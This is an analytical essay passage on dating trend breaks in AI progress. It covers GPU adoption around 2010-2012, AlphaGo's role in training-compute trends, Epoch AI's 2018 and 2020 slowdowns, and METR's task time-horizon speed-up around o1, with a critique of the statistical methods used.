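OpenAI and Sevilla and colleagues both treat GPUs as central to the rise of deep learning, with good technical reason. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which CPUs do slowly because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that most of the necessary algorithms had existed for decades, and that deep networks began to work only when researchers repurposed GPUs, which were designed for other tasks.

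Yet the two groups disagree about when this happened. OpenAI says few people used GPUs for machine learning before 2012. Sevilla and colleagues say that using them to train large models was already common in 2010. Both could be right, because few people trained large models in 2010, and GPUs could have been common among them but rare elsewhere. But the evidence in the appendix is half a dozen papers from about six years, which shows that GPU training was possible and useful, not that it was common.

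Other accounts of the period do not settle the matter:

| Year | Step in the adoption of GPUs |
|---|---|
| 2005 | First small neural networks on GPUs |
| 2007 | CUDA makes GPUs programmable for general use |
| 2009 | A network with 100 million weights |
| 2010 | A record on MNIST; the PyCUDA library opens CUDA to Python programmers |
| 2011 | One of the four ImageNet teams trains a support vector machine on a GPU |
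| 2012 | AlexNet |
| 2013 | Most ImageNet teams use deep convolutional networks |
| 2014 | Almost all of them do |

*Machine Learning in Python* (2020) says GPUs revived deep learning in 2010. NVIDIA (2015), which sells GPUs, dates their widespread use in the ImageNet contest from 2012. Use in the contest is the closest evidence here to a count of users, and it supports the later date, at least for image recognition. Elsewhere, the change came slowly. R&D World reported that Google used about 1,000 CPU servers to train a network, announced in 2012, that learned to recognise cats in YouTube videos. A Stanford team led by Ng later built an equally large network with three GPU servers.

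Ahmed and Wahed (2020) make the most explicit argument for 2012 in *The De-democratization of AI*, which examines whether deep learning shifted AI research towards large companies and elite universities. They argue that hardly anyone expected GPU-trained networks to do so well in the 2012 contest, so they treat it as an external shock, much as Perron treated the oil embargo. They compare ten AI conferences with conferences in other areas of computer science, using 171,394 papers in total. Before 2012, companies had a similar share of the papers in both groups. Afterwards their share rose in AI, and large technology firms published an estimated 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they would have otherwise.

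This is decent evidence that who did AI research changed after 2012, and the comparison group makes it stronger than a bend in a single chart. It is weaker evidence about when researchers took up GPUs. Ahmed and Wahed say that everyone relied mainly on CPUs before 2012, and they quote a 2009 paper by Raina's team, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*, on deep networks being too slow for large applications. But that paper presented GPUs as the remedy. Most of the field was surprised in 2012, but a small group had known about using GPUs this way for years.

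### A one-off gain and a lasting trend

Gradual adoption has no single date, unlike an embargo. An analyst can date it by choosing a threshold, such as the year in which half of new systems train on GPUs, but the result depends on the threshold and the field. In the table above, first use, convenient use and majority use span eight years, so anyone who has already seen a bend in the compute chart can find a stage of adoption to match it.

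Whatever the date of the break, the switch to GPUs would explain a shift in the level of training compute but not a lasting change in its slope. Moving a training run from a CPU to a GPU makes it perhaps 40 times faster, but a laboratory can do this only once. If adoption takes a few years, compute grows unusually fast during those years and then returns to its old growth rate.

On Sevilla and colleagues' fitted line, training compute rose from about $10^{15}$ operations in 2010 to $6 \times 10^{22}$ in early 2022, or about 26 doublings. The pre-2010 rate would have produced about 7. A 40-fold gain from switching to GPUs adds a little over 5, which leaves about 14 doublings that the switch does not explain. OpenAI attributes most of the growth after 2012 to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

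By 2009 or 2010, GPUs let researchers train large networks cheaply. Laboratories also needed a reason to keep buying more of them, which AlexNet plausibly provided. But the contest results came out in autumn 2012, and systems built in response appeared from 2013 onwards. If AlexNet's effect was to increase spending, the break should therefore come in 2013 or later, and a line that starts in January 2012 includes about nine months of systems that AlexNet could not have influenced.

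### Why the choice hardly changes the slopes

Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate lines before and after each of the two dates. The brackets give 95% bootstrap intervals.

| Break at the start of | Systems before | Doubling time before (months) | Systems after | Doubling time after (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19 | 21.3 (16.2 to 31.3) | 98 | 5.6 (5.0 to 6.2) |
| 2012 | 26 | 19.6 (15.6 to 25.0) | 91 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.7) |

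Moving the break between 2010 and 2012 reassigns only seven systems. Adding them to the start of the later period barely changes its slope, because that period already has 91 systems spread over ten years. The earlier slope changes a little more, because the seven are a larger share of that sample and lie at the end of the line, where a point has the most influence. Including them raises the end of the line and shortens the doubling time by 8%, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

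For forecasting, then, the date is close to irrelevant. Both later lines reach the same level in 2022 and continue at almost the same rate. (Epoch AI, in figures from November 2026, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for frontier language models since 2020, which is not far from either.)

The break itself is also well established. The intervals in the table imply that the two slopes differ by roughly ten standard errors, which gives a Wald statistic of around 100, far above Andrews's threshold of about 12 for a break date found by search. Christiano's warning about chance breaks hardly applies to a change this large.

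If moving the break by two years barely changes the slopes, they cannot be used to choose between 2010 and 2012. The levels of the lines help a little. With a break in 2010, the earlier line ends at about $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations and the later one starts five times higher. With a break in 2012, the gap is about thirtyfold, although part of it may be ordinary growth during the year. A kinked line requires the two lines to meet, and extending them until they cross gives a date between about 2008 and 2010 for either split.

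That slightly favours the earlier date. Individual systems typically lie about a factor of ten above or below the line, so the crossing point could easily be wrong by two years or more. A level shift would also leave a gap, and the rapid spread of GPUs might have caused such a shift. AlexNet, at about $5 \times 10^{17}$ operations, lies about five times above the later line. That is unremarkable with this much scatter, so AlexNet doesn't help date the break.

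### How landmarks get into the data

The result depends on which models the analyst includes. Sevilla and colleagues required each system to have a learning component, report experiments and advance the state of the art. Each also had to meet at least one test of notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on earlier results, or use in a notable setting. They relied on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, which had not had time to collect citations. They found candidates in sources including literature reviews, historical accounts and lists of highly cited papers.

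These rules were certain to include AlexNet and most other landmarks that anyone might attach to a break. The dataset has about eight systems a year after 2010. If they were released at random times, 98% of arbitrary dates would have one within three months. A match between a break and a milestone is therefore even less informative than it appeared in the earlier calculation, which assumed three landmarks a year.

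Selecting systems by reputation can also affect the shape of the trend. Sevilla and colleagues note that notable systems tend to be large and recent, and that little-cited papers from decades ago are harder to find than recent ones. They expect a bigger sample to slightly lengthen the doubling time before deep learning and somewhat shorten the recent one. Both changes would make the break larger, so this selection probably did not create it.

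OpenAI's rule was riskier because it selected partly on compute, the quantity it was measuring. It left famous results that used little compute off the chart, though OpenAI said so and listed several of them separately. One was *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet, whereas a doubling time of 3.4 months implies about 100,000-fold growth between the two. The most influential paper of the period would have been far below OpenAI's line, which describes the well-known projects that used the most compute, not landmarks in general.

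The main problem in dating the break is that there are so few early systems. Sevilla and colleagues have 19 systems for the 58 years before 2010, or one every three years, and seven for 2010 and 2011. Only those seven fall between the two candidate dates, and their inclusion in the sample depends partly on a reputation they acquired later. A researcher who learned the history of the field from accounts that begin with AlexNet would probably miss some of the systems from just before it. With so few points, adding two or three could shift the estimated date by a year.

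## AlphaGo: first the start of a new trend, then an outlier

Sevilla and colleagues, who dated deep learning to 2010, also found a second trend break in the same chart. They reported that a group of much larger systems, starting with AlphaGo, split off from the rest in late 2015. In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with more than three times as many systems. It dropped two later versions of AlphaGo as outliers and found that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018.

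DeepMind built several versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games against professionals around New Year 2017. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero followed in December and learned Go, chess and shogi the same way.

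### How AlphaGo came to start a trend

Sevilla and colleagues proposed that one series had split into two, not that a single series had changed slope or level. Ordinary systems continued along the old line, while "large-scale" systems started a new line far above it. The gap is 10 to 100 times in the paper's abstract and 100 to 1,000 times in its conclusion. To fit both trends, the researchers had to decide which line each system belonged to.

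They first marked the systems on the chart that seemed to belong to the new group, then looked for a rule that would select the same ones. For each system, they took the logarithm of its training compute, subtracted the average for systems published at around the same time (within 1.5 or 2 years; the paper gives both figures), and divided by the standard deviation. The result, Z, measures how unusually large a system's compute was for its time. They counted a system published from 2016 on as large-scale if its Z was above 0.76.

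Sevilla and colleagues chose the value 0.76 because it reproduced the selection they had made by eye, a justification they described as "post hoc". The start date is also post hoc, since the trend begins with AlphaGo only because it was the earliest system they marked. They later called the three eras one of the paper's "more speculative contributions".

A threshold of 0.76 is also quite low. If the logarithms of compute followed a single bell curve, about 22% of systems would exceed it without any new trend. In the data for 2016 to 2022, 20 of 83 systems did, or 24%. Two separate groups should also leave few systems near the threshold, but 12 systems fall between 0.54 and 0.76, about twice as many as there would be under a single bell curve.

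### Other thresholds and other landmarks

Sevilla and colleagues listed 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side, including the language model Turing-NLG and the image generator DALL-E. They then tried two lower thresholds. Brackets give 95% bootstrap intervals.

| Large-scale if Z is above | Large-scale systems | Their doubling time (months) | Doubling time of the rest (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
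| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 (7.6 to 21.9) | 6.0 (4.6 to 8.5) |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 (7.8 to 19.5) | 6.0 (4.6 to 8.6) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 (8.3 to 22.1) | 6.7 (4.9 to 9.9) |

The rows differ only slightly, so the exact threshold matters little. This similarity is weaker evidence for a separate trend than it appears, because all three rules select the highest points from the same data and would do so even if the data did not contain two groups.

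The rule may also make the large systems' growth look slower than it was. In the middle of the chart, Z compares a system with both earlier and later ones. At the end there are no later ones, so the average is lower and a system more easily counts as large-scale. With compute growing about fourfold a year, this could lower the threshold in early 2022 by a factor of two or three. The trend line would then include smaller systems at its end, which would flatten it.

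The choice of end points makes a much bigger difference. To compare their results with OpenAI's "AI and compute", Sevilla and colleagues cut the data at AlexNet, AlphaGo Fan and AlphaZero.

| Period | All systems: doubling time (months) | Large-scale | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to AlphaZero (September 2012 to December 2017) | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5), from AlphaGo Fan on | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) |
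| AlphaZero to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) |
| Both periods together | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2), from AlphaGo Fan on | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) |

In every column, growth is slower over the whole period than in either part. This is possible only because the lines fitted to the two parts do not meet. For all systems, the first line ends at about $10^{21}$ operations and the second starts at $5 \times 10^{19}$, so the fit implies that compute fell twentyfold in December 2017. For large-scale systems, the implied fall is about thirtyfold. Compute did not actually fall like this. The gap appears because the period is split just after DeepMind's largest Go programs, which pull up the end of the first line and are not included in the second.

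The large-scale trend has a doubling time of 3.0, 8.7 or 10.7 months, depending on which landmarks are used as its start and end. The 3.0-month estimate is based on seven systems, yet it has the narrowest interval in the table. The bootstrap does not account for the choice of period.

### The case for two trends

Sevilla and colleagues knew that a single trend which slowed after 2017 would also fit. They preferred two trends for three reasons.

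One explanation is that large companies trained these systems, and their budgets presumably allowed them to break with the earlier trend. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, in 2019, and $4.6 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, in 2020. Publicity might have justified the first two, and OpenAI could sell access to the third. But these costs fall over time, which is odd for a trend driven by growing budgets. Sevilla and colleagues say that without inside knowledge it is hard to tell whether such projects were a new category or the continuation of a trend.

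Budgets also do not support dating the break to 2015. Epoch AI's current table of notable models lists AlphaGo Fan at $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, only slightly more than the $3.0 \times 10^{20}$ for SNM-skip, a Google language model from December 2014. If company money was the cause, the natural test would have been to separate company-funded systems from the rest and see whether the two groups diverged. Sorting by funder does not involve compute, so an analyst could have set that rule before looking at the chart.

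The second reason was that the trend among ordinary systems continued undisturbed. Its doubling time was 5.3 months before 2016 and 5.9 months afterwards, and the two lines meet at about $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. This is partly because Sevilla and colleagues removed the points that stood out above the old line, which were the highest quarter of those after 2016, and removed none from before. The remaining points were therefore bound to lie closer to that line. With all systems included, the later line starts about three times higher and has a doubling time of 6.7 months (4.9 to 10.0). The points are so scattered around the line that neither difference is good evidence of a break.

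The third reason was that OpenAI's single trend, with compute doubling every 3.4 months, had failed. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to OpenAI's chart. The compute of the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the trend would have required a system with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. (That is a conservative estimate, since a 3.4-month doubling time from AlexNet to April 2021 implies more than 1,000 times.)

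Lyzhov's result rules out the 3.4-month trend but does not favour two trends over one that slowed down. Sevilla and colleagues thought the large-scale trend better predicted what came after 2017, but they had fitted it to the data from after 2017, so it described those data rather than predicting them.

The large-scale trend does badly when tested against later systems. The fitted line was at about $8 \times 10^{23}$ operations in early 2022, with a doubling time of 9.9 months. That puts it at $2 \times 10^{24}$ in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used $2.1 \times 10^{25}$, ten times as much. By July 2025 the line reaches $1.4 \times 10^{25}$, while xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$, about 35 times as much. Sevilla and colleagues had suggested several causes for the slow growth, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty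 of building large clusters, and limited budgets. These may all have been real, but most of the slow growth did not last.

### Redefining the frontier

In *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024), Epoch AI replaced the Z threshold with a simpler rule that defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Between 2010 and May 2024, the compute of these models grew 5.3-fold a year (90% interval 4.9 to 5.7), doubling every five months. The Z threshold would have given 3.7-fold a year on the same data.

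The new rule is an improvement because anyone can apply it without first looking at which points stand out. The choice of ten hardly matters, since growth is between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year for every number from 5 to 20.

Epoch AI then searched for a break by fitting both kinked lines and lines with a jump. It required at least ten models on each side of the break and kept the date with the lowest BIC. It ran the search with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

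| Master and Zero | Line fitted | BIC | Break date (interval) | Growth per year after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | No break | 239.3 | none | 5.3× (whole period) |
| Included | Kink | 201.4 | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) | 3.3× (2.8 to 4.1) |
| Included | Jump and new slope | 195.1 | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) | 4.4× (3.7 to 5.3) |
| Dropped | No break | 222.4 | none | 5.3× (whole period) |
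| Dropped | Kink | 201.5 | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Dropped | Jump and new slope | 203.2 | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) | 4.8× (3.8 to 6.0) |

(Epoch AI's text calls the interval from October 2016 to August 2019 an 80% interval, but its table labels it 90%. BIC values are comparable only between lines fitted to the same models.)

Epoch AI prefers to summarize the data with the kinked line fitted without the two systems, which shows growth slowing to 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Including them lowers that rate to 3.3-fold, because they pull up the line just before the break, making growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,300-fold at the first rate and about 390-fold at the second, so two systems from 2017 change a five-year forecast by a factor of more than three.

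The two systems also make the date look more precise. Dropping them leaves the best date for the kink at January 2018 but widens its interval from 13 months to 34.

Epoch AI's stated reason for dropping the two was that they were game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games, which makes them poor examples of modern machine learning. This is a better reason than their position on the chart, because it concerns how they worked. But it applies equally to AlphaStar and to OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 by playing itself, and Epoch AI named neither as an exclusion. Epoch AI could easily have stated a rule against all game-playing systems beforehand, but it instead excluded these two because of their effect on the trend.

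Later models suggest that dropping them was right. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of 4.2-fold a year implies $4.8 \times 10^{26}$ operations by July 2025, almost exactly the estimate for Grok 4. Growth of 3.3-fold a year implies less than a third of that estimate, and 5.3-fold, the rate without a slowdown, implies more than three times as much. This is only one model, but it came out after Epoch AI fitted the 2024 line, so it could not have influenced the fit.

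### How strong is the 2018 slowdown?

Without the two systems, the kinked line still beats the straight one by 21 BIC points. BIC penalises the kinked line's extra parameters, so the likelihood-ratio statistic must be at least 21. In large samples, that statistic is comparable to Andrews's Wald statistic, whose rough threshold is 8.68 when the break date is found by search. A chance bend in an otherwise straight line is therefore an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI also found a break preferable in all 1,000 resamples, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the resamples come from data that already contain the bend and so cannot show how often a search finds one where none exists.

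The break improves prediction only slightly. Epoch AI also used cross-validation, which fits the line to nine tenths of the models and measures its error on the rest. Adding the break reduced the mean squared error from 0.53 to 0.51. For Google DeepMind's own top models, BIC favoured a break in January 2018 by 26 points, but adding it slightly increased the cross-validation error, and Epoch AI kept the unbroken line.

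The top-ten rule may have produced some of the slowdown. Almost any new system ranks among the ten largest when a dataset contains few systems, but only exceptional ones do when it contains hundreds. In Epoch AI's current table, the tenth notable system since 2010 appeared in October 2011, so a ranking that started in 2010 would have admitted every system up to then. As the dataset grew, the threshold rose from the size of typical systems to that of extreme ones. This adds to the apparent growth in the early years, but the effect then fades. Using other numbers between 5 and 20 does not remove this problem, because the threshold rises for all of them.

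Notable models as a whole show no such slowdown. Epoch AI found that their growth was 4.1-fold a year (3.7 to 4.6), and no line with a break was reliably better than a straight one. The best line with a break had a slightly worse BIC than the straight line, 1,358 against 1,352, and was better in only 42% of the resamples. It put the break in December 2018, less than a year after the frontier's, but with growth speeding up, to 5.6-fold a year. The search has to return some date, and the data barely constrain this one. Its interval runs from November 2013 to October 2023, and the upper limit for the later growth rate is over 100,000-fold a year.

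### An explanation that followed the date

Epoch AI suggested that a "compute overhang" between 2010 and 2018 might explain the slowdown. In this account, researchers had been running experiments that were small compared with the computing power they could have used. Once they saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly on small clusters of chips. Beyond about $10^{22}$ operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed. Epoch AI wrote that it did not have enough information to identify the cause and was not confident in this explanation.

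The idea is reasonable, and unlike the switch to GPUs, it explains why growth could be unusually fast for several years and then settle down. But it adds no support to the date, because the same explanation would have worked if the search had returned 2016 or 2020. The assumed limit for small clusters would just have been lower for 2016 and higher for 2020.

Unlike many such explanations, this one includes a quantity that someone can check. According to Epoch AI's current estimates, the first notable model above $10^{22}$ operations was a version of NVIDIA's language model Megatron-LM, in September 2019. That is 20 months after the estimated break and just outside its interval. The late date does not refute the explanation, because the limit is approximate and a vision model had come close to it in May 2018. But an analyst who started from the overhang would have looked for the slowdown in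 2019 rather than at the beginning of 2018.

In a 2023 analysis of Epoch AI's data, Lohn had reported a slowdown after about 2017. According to Epoch AI, he used models within 10% of the previous compute record, and a kinked line fit better than a straight one by 32 BIC points. The agreement supports the existence of a bend in these data, but it is not independent confirmation, because both analyses use the same database and selecting models by their closeness to the record makes the result even more sensitive to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

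Sevilla and colleagues had already seen this in 2022 when they looked only at record-setting systems. They found a jump around September 2015, but the change in growth afterwards depended on the same two programs. In their table, the doubling time from 2016 on is 8.5 months with the pair and 7.5 without it, compared with 7.2 months before 2016. (In their text, the figure with the pair is a year.) They treated this as a side result and kept both systems in the main analysis.

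### The language-model slowdown of 2020

Epoch AI found another slowdown among language models. A single straight line fitted to the ten largest at any time, from June 2017 to May 2024, gives growth of about tenfold a year. Allowing the line to bend improves the BIC by 15 points and puts the bend in June 2020, with growth of 5.0-fold a year (3.1 to 7.3) afterwards. Allowing a jump as well gives the same date and almost the same BIC, but growth of 6.7-fold a year. For all notable language models together, the straight line is again the better model.

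Epoch AI notes that the break is close to the launch of GPT-3, which OpenAI released at the end of May 2020. But the 90% interval runs from April 2019 to December 2021, long enough to contain about eight landmarks at a rate of three a year. Besides GPT-3, it includes T5, Google's large text model of October 2019, and Codex, OpenAI's programming model of July 2021. The point estimate falls within a month of GPT-3's release by coincidence, and GPT-3 would have been just as easy to mention if the estimate had been six months earlier or later.

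The proposed cause is more convincing than the overhang. Language models started well below the largest AI systems, grew quickly while they caught up, and then had to grow at the frontier's pace because they had become the frontier. This explanation predicts both the direction of the change and the later growth rate, and the catch-up can be dated by comparing language models with other systems instead of looking for a bend in the trend. In the Epoch AI table, Megatron-LM took the overall record in September 2019, AlphaStar took it at the end of October, and GPT-3 passed both in May 2020. The explanation therefore supports a window of about nine months, which is narrower than the bootstrap interval.

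Even so, starting the series at a landmark helped to create the fast early growth. Epoch AI chose June 2017 because earlier data were scarce and because Google researchers published the transformer that month. The original transformer used $7.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations. GNMT, Google's translation system from nine months earlier, used $6.6 \times 10^{21}$, about 900 times as much, and was the largest notable model of any kind at the time. A series that included GNMT would have started much higher and might have shown a smaller slowdown, or none.

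### AlphaGo Zero becomes an ordinary system

AlphaGo's place in the data has changed again since 2024. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* describes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models above $10^{23}$ operations, with over ten times the compute of any predecessor. The current Epoch AI table lists AlphaGo Zero at $6.5 \times 10^{20}$ and AlphaGo Master at $3.4 \times 10^{20}$, both below AlphaGo Lee. The figure for AlphaGo Zero has fallen by a factor of about 500.

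This is far more than the usual error. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, even its most speculative figures should usually be right to within a factor of about 31. Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't list the revision, but the arithmetic suggests that the definition changed. Epoch AI's standard method multiplies the operations needed to run the network once by three, and then by the number of training examples. DeepMind trained its largest AlphaGo Zero network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 board positions, and running that network once takes about $3.4 \times 10^{10}$ operations. This gives a total of $6.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The current figure therefore seems to count only the updates to the network, and not the millions of games it played against itself to produce those positions.

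Both definitions are defensible, but they lead to very different histories. Using the old figure, Lyzhov found that the record doubled ten times between 2015 and 2018 and less than once in the next three years. With the current figures, it doubled about 4.5 times from April 2015 to April 2018 and about 5.5 times over the next three years. The stall that helped persuade Sevilla and colleagues that there was a separate large-scale trend has disappeared, and so has most of the gap between AlphaGo Fan and earlier systems.

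The revision does not directly affect the 2018 slowdown, because Epoch AI's preferred estimate already left the two systems out. That estimate still depends on the few systems at the start of the data. In the current table, the record grew about 9-fold a year from May 2010 to January 2018, and about 4.5-fold a year from then to July 2025. Starting from the September 2010 record, four months later, lowers the first rate to 5-fold and almost eliminates the slowdown. A regression through many models is less fragile than this comparison of end points, but it relies on the same few early systems.

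Epoch AI now fits a single line to 428 notable models since 2010, with growth of 4.4-fold a year in its headline and 4.7-fold in its table of results. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives no revised date for the 2018 or 2020 slowdown. It reports that the training compute of frontier language models, now defined as the top five, has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. This trend line starts in 2020, although the 2024 search could date the 2020 slowdown only to within almost three years.

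## o1 and the speed-up in AI task length

The trend break that people associate with o1 is in the length of task a model can finish on its own, which is an output of AI progress rather than an input like training compute. OpenAI released the first version of o1, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The usual evidence for the break is a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

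A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. METR assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to pick out a shell script from four file names (3 seconds). A long one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours).
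2. Skilled professionals attempted the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate where there are none.
3. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or failure.
4. METR fitted a curve for each model, which gives the chance of success $p$ on a task of length $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

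Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on two thirds of half-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of $h$ against each model's release date and fits a straight line to find the doubling time.

Estimates of individual horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. But much of the error comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models alike, so the slope of the trend is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

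### Seven months, or perhaps three

In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249). It rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Kwa and colleagues also saw signs of a speed-up. In early exploratory work, models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months. They did not trust this enough to extrapolate from it, so they wrote 66 very short tasks to measure older models and lengthen the series. In the final data, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run line, but only six models dated from 2024 or 2025, and the gap was hard to distinguish from noise.

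Estimates of the doubling time of AI task length in 2024 vary widely. The first version of the paper gives 104 days in one comparison, and a later version gives 143. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimates about 185 days, compared with 135 for 2025 and 210 historically. By his figures, most of the speed-up came in 2025, but by the first version's figures it had already happened in 2024.

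The choice of trend greatly affects forecasts. Kwa and colleagues asked when a model would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours). The long-run trend gives a central estimate of late 2029. Using only the models from 2024 and 2025 brings the date forward by about two and a half years.

METR splits its data at 1 January 2024 rather than at a model release. This avoids tying the break to a landmark, but it doesn't mean the break was chosen in advance, because the 2024 models drew attention when progress appeared to speed up. The split also gives little information about when the trend changed, because a speed-up in September would steepen the 2024 trend line too.

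### New tasks and a faster trend

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the measurements. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. This brought the total to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different testing software and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Brackets give 95% intervals where METR reports them.

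| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks (days) | Doubling time, revised tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

The figure for all years did not change, but the recent trend became steeper. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

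Two models account for nearly all of the change since 2024. With the original tasks, the horizon rose from 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in May 2024, to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 113 days. With the revised tasks and software, it rose from about 5 minutes to 320 minutes, doubling every 93 days. Most of the difference comes from the lower score for GPT-4o, at the start of the period.

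METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 for the revision, so the line since 2019 joins old measurements of those three models to new measurements of everything later. Lowering the estimate for GPT-4 but not for its predecessors makes growth look slower before 2023 and faster afterwards. OpenAI's compute chart had a similar join at AlexNet, although the change of slope there was much larger.

A statistical error also steepened the trend slightly. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a penalty term in the curve fitting had lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. METR removed the penalty in March 2026, after publishing the doubling times above, and some recent horizons fell by up to 20%. A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling. Horizons have doubled six times since GPT-4o, so a fall of that size would lengthen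 the recent doubling time by about 5%, which is too little to explain the speed-up.

### A break before o1-preview

METR's calendar-year split cannot show whether the change came with o1. One independent analyst fitted a kinked line to the record-setting models and estimated the date of the kink from the data. The kinked line had a lower BIC than a straight one. The analyst then refitted both lines several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models, and concluded that the kinked line was clearly better.

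The best break date was around February or March 2024, about six months before o1-preview. o1-preview could not have caused a speed-up that began before it existed, and OpenAI's training method could not have affected other companies' models that early unless those companies had developed something similar themselves.

A reader who had worked with such regressions warned that the location of the bend is often unstable, and asked for the break dates from the refits. They were:

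| Percentile of the refits | Break date |
|---|---|
| 5th | January 2023 |
| 25th | Late February 2024 |
| 50th | Late April 2024 |
| 75th | Early May 2024 |
| 95th | Mid-May 2024 |

At least 95% of the refits therefore place the break four months or more before o1-preview. This is weaker evidence against o1 as the cause than the table suggests. When each refit keeps four fifths of the data, the refits resemble one another, and for a well-behaved estimate their spread is only about half the true sampling error.

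The late dates also cluster just before 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Its task length of 9.2 minutes was barely longer than the 8.6 minutes of a GPT-4 version from the previous November. Five weeks later, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet doubled the record to 18.7 minutes. A kinked line tends to bend at a low point before a climb, so the sharp upper limit on the dates may come from GPT-4o alone.

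The analyst also argued that several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the best example. When o1-preview came out in September, its horizon of 22.2 minutes was only 19% longer than that of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In October Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still without built-in reasoning, which overtook o1-preview with a horizon of 29.6 minutes. The horizons alone give no reason to pick o1-preview as the model that changed the trend.

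### What else could have caused it

The analyst considered three causes of the speed-up. The first was training on human ratings of a model's answers, which makes chatbots more helpful, but OpenAI had used it in InstructGPT in early 2022, two years before the speed-up. The second was an undisclosed technique, but the analyst thought that a method important enough to change the trend permanently would have become common knowledge. The third was built-in reasoning, which fitted better than the other two but still came months after the speed-up began.

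Readers suggested other explanations for the speed-up, including cleaner training data. The most plausible was reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers, such as programming tasks. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The resulting model doesn't have to write out long reasoning. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had used this method for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering.

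This would explain why the trend changed before o1-preview. But Anthropic had not said how it trained the model, and the readers inferred its training from the same strong performance they wanted to explain. One reader suggested that the cause was a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published in 2024. The same reader said the break could safely be moved to the middle of the year if outside knowledge supported a later date, but that flexibility would let almost any development of 2024 fit.

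### From a date to a type of model

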